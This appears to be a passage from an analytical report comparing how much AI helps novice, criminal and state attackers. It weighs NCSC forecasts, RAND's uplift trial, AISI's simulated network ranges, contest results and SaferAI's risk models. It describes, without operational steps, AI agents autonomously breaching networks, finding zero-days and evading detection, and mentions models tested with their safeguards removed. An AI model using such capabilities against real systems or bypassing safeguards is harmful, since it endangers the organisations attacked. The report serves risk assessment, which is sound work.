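| AI will improve existing methods more than it creates new ones | January 2024, May 2025 | Held |
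| Exploit building will continue to rely on human expertise in the near term | January 2024 | Held at first, no longer true |
| Skilled attackers who adapt or build models will get better at finding zero-days (highly likely) | May 2025 | Right about zero-days, too narrow about which models could find them |
| AI tools will increase attacks on known flaws by 2027 (almost certain) | May 2025 | Capability shown, rise in attacks not yet clear |
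| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (unlikely) | May 2025 | Done in simulation, without defenders |

The NCSC (2024) reported in its Annual Review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency was assessing its own judgement and attacks can also increase for other reasons, such as a new ransomware group or a badly flawed product.

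The evidence on methods is better. In its 2025 Annual Review, the NCSC said attackers were using AI to improve existing tactics, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50 in past year uk security agency says*. It said state hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea used language models for purposes such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. Constantin reports that a year later, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways.

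The NCSC's worst forecasting errors were about expertise. It expected exploit building to need human experts, and gains in zero-days to need specialised models. Within a year of the second forecast, Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model, found thousands of serious zero-days. These errors matter for the ranking of attackers because the NCSC had used the same requirements to conclude that only top states would manage the most advanced uses of AI. If a general-purpose model supplies the expertise, less skilled attackers with access to one can gain more than the NCSC expected.

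They do not prove that top states gained less. A state unit may have received the same help, or more, without anyone outside government noticing. Anthropic used Mythos to find flaws before anyone used it in attacks, so its results show what attackers might do rather than what they have done. In November 2026, according to Martin, developers were fixing flaws at a record pace, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

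The forecast about automated attacks is harder to judge. The models in AISI's test worked without human help, which contradicts the NCSC's flat statement that skilled people would have to stay involved. But no security team was defending the simulated network, so the NCSC could reasonably say that a real advanced attack would be harder.

### What a reader can check

Fixed probability words make forecasts easier to check. "Unlikely" allows for a chance of roughly one in three, so a single surprise does not show that the NCSC was wrong, and a fair test needs many forecasts. If the agency called 20 events highly likely, about 16 to 18 should happen. It was too cautious if all 20 happened and far too confident if only ten did.

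Few of the NCSC's statements about AI allow such a test. The prediction that AI will make attacks "more effective" is almost impossible to check without knowing what the same attackers would have done without it. The prediction about ransomware on critical infrastructure is easier to test because it names an event and a date, but somebody still has to decide what counts as AI-powered malware. If a ransomware group uses a coding assistant as ordinary programmers do, the prediction could come true in an attack that would have happened anyway, which would not be evidence of uplift.

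Successive forecasts are also difficult to compare. In May 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase attacks on known flaws by 2027. In June 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The second forecast has a later date and a weaker probability word, but it is about something narrower and more severe, so the change does not mean the NCSC had become less worried.

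The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but it publishes its conclusions without the underlying evidence. Outside researchers can test the claim that a model needs good exploit data to write evasive malware, but not the claim that some states may hold enough of that data. They can't even learn whether the second claim came from an intercepted message or an analyst's guess.

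Combining sources has a clear advantage, though. An analyst who sees a state unit's private communications can discover AI use that an incident responder would miss because it leaves no trace on a victim's computer. The NCSC also has its own incident team, so it sees some of what responders see. The claim that agencies know about states and responders know about criminals is therefore too simple in its case.

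Its caseload is nevertheless a selective sample. In the year to August 2026 the team received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 (fewer than one in five) and rated 80 as nationally significant. Many victims report nothing. RUSI reports that Horne has attributed about 75% of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. An agency with such cases will learn much more about states and the most damaging criminals than about a novice who steals from small firms.

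The NCSC also has an interest in emphasising the threat. Its job is to persuade organisations to improve their security, and frightening forecasts help it do that. Martin reports that it plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the country, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. None of this makes the forecasts wrong. In the same review, the NCSC said defenders would keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, which it would be unlikely to say if it only wanted to frighten people.

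### CrowdStrike and the case for the middle tier

The security company CrowdStrike has judged that moderately resourced groups, the middle tier of attackers, benefit most from AI. Its judgment is the clearest support for this view, which Lim also argues in a CSIS commentary with examples of individual attacks.

Lim's explanation that these groups lacked staff and money rather than skill is more convincing now than it would have been in January 2024. Models then gave advice and wrote text, which saved a criminal group some time, but the group still had to carry out the attack itself. Agents that do much of the work relieve a staff shortage far more directly. This may explain part of the disagreement with the NCSC's table, which assessed an earlier generation of AI.

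Another part of the difference may come from the labels. The NCSC's 2024 table names no countries. Lim puts North Korea in the middle of the range, but someone impressed by its cryptocurrency thefts could put it in the top tier. The same evidence of North Korean gains would then count against the claim that top states gain least. Comparing CrowdStrike's judgement with the NCSC's requires knowing which groups each has in mind.

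CrowdStrike sees some attackers better than others. It sells threat intelligence, incident response and software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Its customers are organisations that pay for protection, so it has a good view of the groups that attack such organisations. It sees less of novices who defraud individuals, and it can miss spies who avoid detection.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose AI doubles every tier's successful break-ins from 100 to 200 a year. A security company sees 10% of the lower tier's break-ins, 60% of the middle tier's and, at first, 10% of the top tier's. AI also helps the top tier hide, so the company then sees only 5% of that tier's break-ins.

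| | Real break-ins, before and after AI | Seen before AI | Seen after AI | Increase the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 100 → 200 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Middle tier | 100 → 200 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Top tier | 100 → 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The company would conclude that the middle tier had gained most and the top tier nothing, although all three had gained the same. Comparing ratios instead of totals would correct the error for the lower tier, because the company sees that tier's break-ins double, but not for the top tier, whose attacks have become harder to detect. This worry is realistic, since the NCSC judged in 2025 that by 2027 skilled attackers would highly likely be using AI to help them avoid detection.

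A security company's commercial interests also affect which findings it publicises. Most companies have little that an elite foreign spy unit wants, but nearly all have money that a ransomware group could extort. A warning about moderately resourced groups is therefore relevant to more potential customers than a warning about elite ones. CrowdStrike could still be right, and it would lose credibility with those customers if its warnings had nothing to do with the attacks they faced.

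Agreement between companies and governments also calls for some caution, because the NCSC uses industry knowledge in its assessments. A security company's view can reappear in an official judgement, and a reader who counts both as separate evidence may be counting the same incidents twice.

CrowdStrike's claim about the middle tier can be tested publicly. Comparing how many victims each group attacks, how long each attack takes and how many people the group employs before and after it began using AI would show whether AI had relieved its shortage of labour. But the comparison with the top tier needs the same figures for state units, and most of what anyone knows about those units is classified.

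## Controlled tests of people with AI and of AI agents alone

Researchers who can't watch real attackers can stage attacks themselves. They build a network or a set of hacking exercises, choose the attackers and the AI model, and record which attackers succeed. A randomised trial directly measures uplift, which is how much AI adds to what an attacker could do anyway. Testing an AI agent alone shows what the model can do, but researchers still have to work out the uplift for a particular attacker.

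### RAND's trial of novices and technical users

RAND ran its randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges that RAND had built into three attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

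Most of the differences between people with and without AI were too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, as one would expect if less skilled attackers gain more.

The trial was too small to establish that pattern. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half finished, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way, so a gain of 18 points would be compatible with no gain. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain gain from another. On the same assumptions, its margin of error would be about 31 points, and the gap RAND observed was only 13. A trial would need nearly 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting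 a gap of that size.

The 18 points are also an absolute gain. Rises from 5% to 23% and from 50% to 68% are both 18 points, but the relative uplift is a factor of 4.6 for the first and 1.4 for the second.

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on, without making them much better at every later step. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI will increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases each person's chance of success.

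Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures were not statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weak novices finish slowly instead of giving up, they lowered the AI group's average speed, and the real gain was larger than measured.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured the uplift from commercial models with their safeguards in place. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

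RAND designed the trial to study lower-skilled attackers, and both of its groups resemble the lower tier. Someone with a technical job and some security training is far less capable than a ransomware group with ten experienced professionals, and the gap to a state unit is much larger. The comparison between 18 and 5 points covers only the lower tier, so it can't support the claim that the best state hackers gain least.

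### The June 2026 retest

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, newer models had made its results out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers typed simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

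People in the trial used AI as a chatbot. A chatbot suggests a command, but the user has to run it, understand the output and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent does all of that itself, so the user's skill matters much less. The trial's participants had up to eight hours, and almost none finished the harder challenges. That result reflects the chatbots of August 2025 and is a poor guide to what a novice could do a year later.

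The retest did not measure uplift, because it had no novices and no comparison group. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and they knew that each challenge had a solution. A novice might not manage to install Claude Code, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, or might give up when it stalls. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The researchers take this as a warning that half-repaired systems could be easier for the next attacker to exploit, but it also means that at least one result overstates what the agent could do from a fresh start.

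A test of an agent alone can still set a minimum for uplift, because anyone who can run the model can simply leave the work to it:

uplift in success rate ≥ model's success rate alone − attacker's success rate without AI

If the agent solves every challenge, a novice who would have solved 5% of them alone gains 95 percentage points, a technical user who would have solved 40% gains 60, and a professional who would have solved them all gains only time. The weakest attackers gain most simply because they had the most room to improve, which is the ceiling argument again. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time and a professional team succeeds 60% of the time without it, the formula gives a minimum gain below zero, which doesn't show whether the team might gain a great deal from working with the agent or nothing. Tests of agents alone are therefore much more informative about novices than about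 experts.

The minimum also assumes that the attacker can get the model to comply and can point it at a target it can reach, both of which the researchers arrange in a test.

### How the difficulty of a test affects the ranking

A researcher can change which group gains most just by making the exercises easier or harder. The success rates below are invented.

| Exercise | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI | Larger absolute uplift |
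|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do it alone | 10% | 95% | 70% | 98% | Novice (85 points against 28) |
| The model needs expert guidance | 0% | 5% | 30% | 60% | Expert (30 points against 5) |
| Too hard for anyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Neither |

RAND's harder chains were close to the bottom row in 2025, because almost nobody finished them, and in the top row by April 2026. If they passed through the middle row in between, a trial held then could have found that skilled people gained most. A trial's ranking therefore depends on its date and difficulty as well as its participants, and real targets span every level of difficulty at any given time.

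### NeuroGrid, where two measures disagree

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, ran a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges in nine subjects. In March 2026, it published results comparing 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams.

AI-assisted teams' advantage in challenges solved was smallest among the top performers. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, their solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team. AI-assisted teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges and shrank on the hardest ones, three of which no AI-assisted team completed.

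The order reverses when teams are judged by speed. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with AI finished challenges 312% faster than elite teams without it, or about four times as fast. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. RAND found the opposite, with novices gaining more speed than technical participants. But RAND's participants used chatbots, and its technical group was probably weaker than NeuroGrid's elite.

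The solve rates can also support either ranking. The top AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and the top human-only teams 16%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Across all teams, the AI-assisted solve rate was 3.2 times the human-only rate, so the gain could exceed 11 points only if the average human-only team solved more than 5% of the challenges, or about two of the 36. More than half of the human-only teams solved none. So AI quite possibly gave elite teams a smaller relative uplift but a larger absolute one.

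SecurityBrief also reports that elite teams' output rose by as much as 4.1 times. This looks like the speed figure restated, since the top teams' solve rate was only 1.69 times as high with AI.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI, because the teams chose whether to use it. Teams that connected an AI agent to a hacking contest may have been keener or more skilled than average, in which case they would have done better without AI too. The elite figures also come from very few teams. If "top 5%" means the top 5% of each group, it compares about six AI-assisted teams with about 48 human-only ones.

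Hack The Box classed teams as elite based on their results in the same contest, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. A better design would rank the teams in an earlier contest without AI and then assign agents at random.

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, concluded that AI works best in the hands of well-trained people. Its commercial interest doesn't make the conclusion false, and it also published figures that show large gains for weaker teams. Still, that interest is a reason to want the experiment repeated by a group that doesn't sell training.

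### AISI's simulated company networks

Contest challenges usually test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built cyber ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with the steps divided into nine groups. The attack ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power plants.

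AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the average run on The Last Ones completed 1.7 steps with GPT-4o and 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

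This matters for the ranking because it lets attackers buy progress instead of learning how to make it. But each tenfold increase in spending brought roughly the same number of extra steps. A state that spends a thousand times as much as a criminal gets three of those increases, which is useful but far less than a thousandfold advantage.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In AISI's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer version, which did better on both ranges. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected users in April, and puts the stronger one about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. People who disagree about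 how good Mythos Preview is may be talking about different versions.

By the end of the year AISI had moved on to a much harder range, Zero Energy.

| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average, with the smaller budget |
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
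| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak route, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices.

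GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On RAND's scale of attackers, even an OC1 amateur with a budget of $1,000 could pay for five typical runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the price would not be what stops a criminal from doing this today.

The main obstacle is access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the models without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI reserves the more permissive version for a smaller group of approved security users, whom it monitors, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test more closely matches the situation of an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or has an equally capable model of his own.

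In setting up the test, AISI also mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Thesis9 adds that AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The distinction matters for the tiers because a ransomware group can buy a foothold from an access broker, so a model that is good at the rest of the attack may be all it needs. A spy who wants to get into one particular ministry may find nobody selling access to it.

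Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, both Astra models did original security research inside the network, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This fits less well with the idea that AI has little to offer experts, because original research could help a professional, while textbook techniques mostly help people who don't already know them. Whether a state unit would learn anything from the research depends on what the unit already knows.

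A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both meet the threshold. Unlike a threshold of "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, this is a standard for capability that specifies no attacker or baseline. A model could therefore meet it while adding little to what the best state units can do.

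### Irregular's tests on real software

AISI's networks are simulations, but the security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server.

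| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular set the levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be. The predictions were not very good, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The zeros in the last row do fit the view that models still have little to offer on problems that only the best hackers can solve. But a model that scores zero when working alone might still help an expert who could steer it.

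Irregular also concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which requires attacks on hardened targets. The two organisations tested different systems, and neither has a measure of "hardened" that the other could apply.

The evasion results, which measure how well a model avoids detection, matter most for judging what spies gain. On a separate set of small, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an operation needed five evasion successes in a row and each were independent, the model would go undetected about 4% of the time. Real evasion tasks are not independent, and an expert could take over that part of the work. Still, the models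 improved least at the skill state hackers need most, which supports the claim that these hackers gain less from them than a thief in a hurry does.

### How the models compare with human experts

Some reports contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours with the five months that Zero Energy took. Thesis9 points out that people spent those five months building the network, not breaking into it. A fair comparison would need the time a professional team takes to attack the same network.

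AISI first estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, then raised the estimate to 20, which suggests how rough such figures are. Counting steps can exaggerate a model's progress. The best run in the comparison of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours originally estimated (43%).

AISI has better human data for its shorter tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take eight hours or more, every time, although AISI had deliberately limited the number of tokens. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit. Twelve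 hours is a tiny fraction of the work in an OC5 operation.

Few researchers have tested models and professionals on the same real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 computers. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Other agent systems did worse than most of the professionals, so much of ARTEMIS's success came from the software the researchers built around the model.

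This is probably the closest public evidence on the middle tier, whose supposed weakness is a shortage of skilled staff. At those prices, a criminal group could run three agents for the cost of one specialist. But the agents produced more false alarms than the people did, and someone has to sort through them. The study also compared the ten professionals with the agents instead of having them work together, so it shows that an agent can replace some skilled labour, but not how much a skilled team gains from having one.

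### Why no public test settles the matter for state hackers

No public trial has included top-tier operators. Members of state hacking units can't easily volunteer for a university study, and their employers would not want outsiders to time them. The strongest participants in these tests are contest winners and commercial security specialists. They may be as clever as anyone in a state unit, but they don't have the unit's stock of zero-days, its intercepted communications or the help of its staff.

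Most of the tests also have nobody defending the network. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team watching and responding. On a real network, a model that sets off dozens of alerts may lose its access within minutes, or nobody may read the alerts. The results are therefore a better guide to attacks on neglected networks, which criminals can choose to target, than to attacks on a well-guarded network that state hackers have been ordered to break into.

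The tests also leave out the consequences of failure, since a contestant who fails can try again. Real attackers, especially state units, will sometimes decline to use a model that scores well in a test, because they can't predict what it will do.

Other features of the tests lower the results. RAND allowed eight hours and NeuroGrid three days, while a state unit can prepare for a year. AISI's models worked on Zero Energy without internet access, and AISI regards their results as a lower bound. An expert team could give a model better tools, private data and many more attempts than any of these researchers did. The public results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps the top tier, and there is no way to tell which from the tests alone.

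Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Adding defenders would not be enough to measure uplift for the top tier. To do that, a government would have to give a frontier model to a randomly chosen half of its own hackers, then score all of them on whether they get in and how long they stay hidden. If it ran this test in secret, only people with a security clearance would know the result.

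## Risk models built on expert estimates

Risk models rely on expert elicitation where no test exists, as with elite state hackers or the cost of a real break-in. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges from specialists. The most detailed public example for cyber attacks is a December 2025 study led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks. The distinction between efficacy, volume and target uplift comes from this study. Its nine models cover attacks ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a top state unit, and they show no uniform relationship between an attacker's skill and the gain from AI.

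*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Modelers choose attack scenarios, break each one into factors such as the number of attackers, and estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI. They then pick a measure of AI ability, ask experts how each factor would change as AI improves, and combine the answers in a simulation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that even rough numbers are useful because they are easier to check than words such as "significantly".

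SaferAI measured AI ability with two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The study compares a baseline without useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected. The best models at that date solved about half of Cybench and about an eighth of the tasks in BountyBench's hardest version. SaferAI assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do nothing new in response.

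### Ransomware against small firms

In one scenario, a group of about ten professionals rents ransomware from its makers in return for a share of the ransom. The group finds a firm of 75 to 250 employees that has an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system, breaks in, and copies and encrypts the firm's files.

SaferAI found no count of such groups, so it started from an estimate of 700 "affiliates", the attackers who rent ransomware. It assumed that about 200 of them were ten-person groups and that 40% of these groups attacked firms of this size. Of the groups that did, it assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of that subset got in through software flaws. This gives about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

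Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, mostly for recovery, because SaferAI assumes that only 30% of victims pay the ransom. The harm formula then gives:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of nine steps, all of which must succeed. Four steps already had a chance of 85% or more, so SaferAI did not ask how AI would change them. The table shows the other five, along with the number of groups and attempts. The figures for attacks with AI are the most likely values estimated by a language model playing the part of experts.

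| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting files and disrupting systems | 80% | 82% |

No figure rises by more than a quarter, but multiplying them together raises the chance of success from 6.4% to about 10%, and the number of successful attacks from 128 to about 265 a year. These results are rough because they use only the most likely values, while SaferAI simulates whole ranges. It drew 100,000 combinations, and 90% of the resulting yearly losses with AI lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a range far wider than a doubling.

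### Results by attacker

| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Rose most |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rose |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal and sell access | Rose |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
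| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller power company | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large power company | Rose |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | Fell |

The two ends of the table fit the common argument, since amateurs gained most and elite spies lost ground. The middle fits badly, because expected losses rose for sabotage by capable states but fell for ransomware against large firms, even though the argument puts established criminal groups among the main winners. Attempts per attacker were also not the largest source of change in any scenario, although each criminal group should attempt many more attacks if AI mainly relieved a shortage of staff.

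But the scenarios can't isolate the effect of an attacker's skill, because no two differ only in the attacker. Two pairs keep the attacker and the general method the same and change the size of the target. The estimated risk from phishing by amateurs may have risen most because AI helps with phishing, not because it helps amateurs. SaferAI also favoured scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the rise in seven of the nine is weak evidence about attacks in general.

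The phishing result is also weak because neither benchmark tests persuasive writing. The language model's stated reasons for its estimates were that AI can write personalised emails and research victims, which are reasonable but have little to do with the benchmark scores. For ransom negotiation, SaferAI used Cybench partly because it contains cryptography puzzles, and acknowledged that the fit was poor.

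The benchmarks also no longer reflect the AI that attackers can use. Newer models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra are probably closer to the study's hypothetical AI than to its October 2025 setting. Expected losses rose further with the hypothetical AI than in the October 2025 setting, but the spies' chance of success was about the same in both.

### Why espionage fell

Part of the fall reflects a judgement about the AI of the time. The language model wrote that AI tools would hinder and sometimes mislead skilled operators, although an elite unit could limit the damage. Because the factors are multiplied together, small reductions in several of them produced a larger reduction overall.

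The rest came from how the language model expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution with this average:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is most likely 10, with a range of 1 to 40. The average is 13.5, because the high end pulls it up. Now suppose the estimate with AI is most likely 11, with a range of 8 to 14. The average is 11. The most likely value has risen, but the average has fallen by almost a fifth, purely because the second range is narrower and more symmetrical.

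SaferAI found this in the espionage and large-firm ransomware scenarios, but did not work out how much of each fall it caused. The espionage result is therefore poor evidence that elite spies gain least. The large-firm result is equally poor evidence that organised criminals do not gain a lot, especially since the number of successful attacks in that scenario rose modestly.

### A language model in place of experts

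SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of ability on each factor's benchmark, giving 50 best guesses with uncertainty ranges and reasons. The experts then revised their answers after discussing them in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, describes the same obstacles: few people understand both AI and the field at risk, and expert estimates are expensive to collect.

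For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists. One was a threat analyst who had worked in intelligence. That description may change how the model reasons, but it can't give it classified knowledge, so the estimates for state units rest on public sources. Another description included a bias towards conservative estimates of attackers' abilities, which may have lowered the results. One human expert checked all the model's estimates for implausible values.

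Both the humans and the model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as attacker numbers and costs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the model's figures for attackers, attempts and harm are each half the humans', its total is an eighth of theirs. The two groups' estimates of how much AI raises total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

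A model that halved every estimate would still rank the tiers correctly, so the error matters for the ranking only if it varies between tiers. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop were encouraged that some simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of humans or with known results. High correlation is good evidence for a ranking, though not for the size of a loss. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on language models as stand-in experts, cites an earlier study that found only moderate correlation. The models' ratings in that study tended to be too high, the opposite of the error SaferAI found. SaferAI had no human estimates for espionage, so it could not check whether the model's error was similar there.

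### What the human experts disagreed about

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A minority of very high values also had a large effect on the result. The human experts' average for total risk with AI was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

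They also disagreed about how ransomware works as a business. Some thought the main barrier to becoming an affiliate was not technical, noting that the ransomware group LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new attackers to work alone, using old, published ransomware, but an objection was that threats are more credible from a group with a known name. When discussing the number of attempts, some stressed the time AI would save on technical work, while others asked whether groups would want the attention that more attacks bring.

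Some experts expected AI to help the weaker OC3 groups but add little for the stronger ones, which is the ceiling argument applied within a single tier. According to the workshop discussion, the top eight access brokers account for 80% of listings, and activity is probably similarly concentrated among affiliates. If so, AI could make the average group much more capable without adding much harm, because the weaker groups carry out few of the attacks.

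The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

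### Baselines without the failures

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that cyber experts have an advantage over biological weapons experts because they can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. SaferAI's experience suggests that the advantage is smaller than it looks. Those sources record flaws and successful break-ins, but calculating a success rate also requires data on failed attempts, which attackers don't publish and victims may never notice.

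Suppose investigators know that a group succeeded 20 times last year. It may have tried 40 times and succeeded in half, or tried 400 times and succeeded in 5%. The harm is the same in both cases, but AI could at most double the success rate in the first, while it could raise it up to twentyfold in the second. The ceiling argument depends on how much room the group has to improve, and nobody knows that without data on failures.

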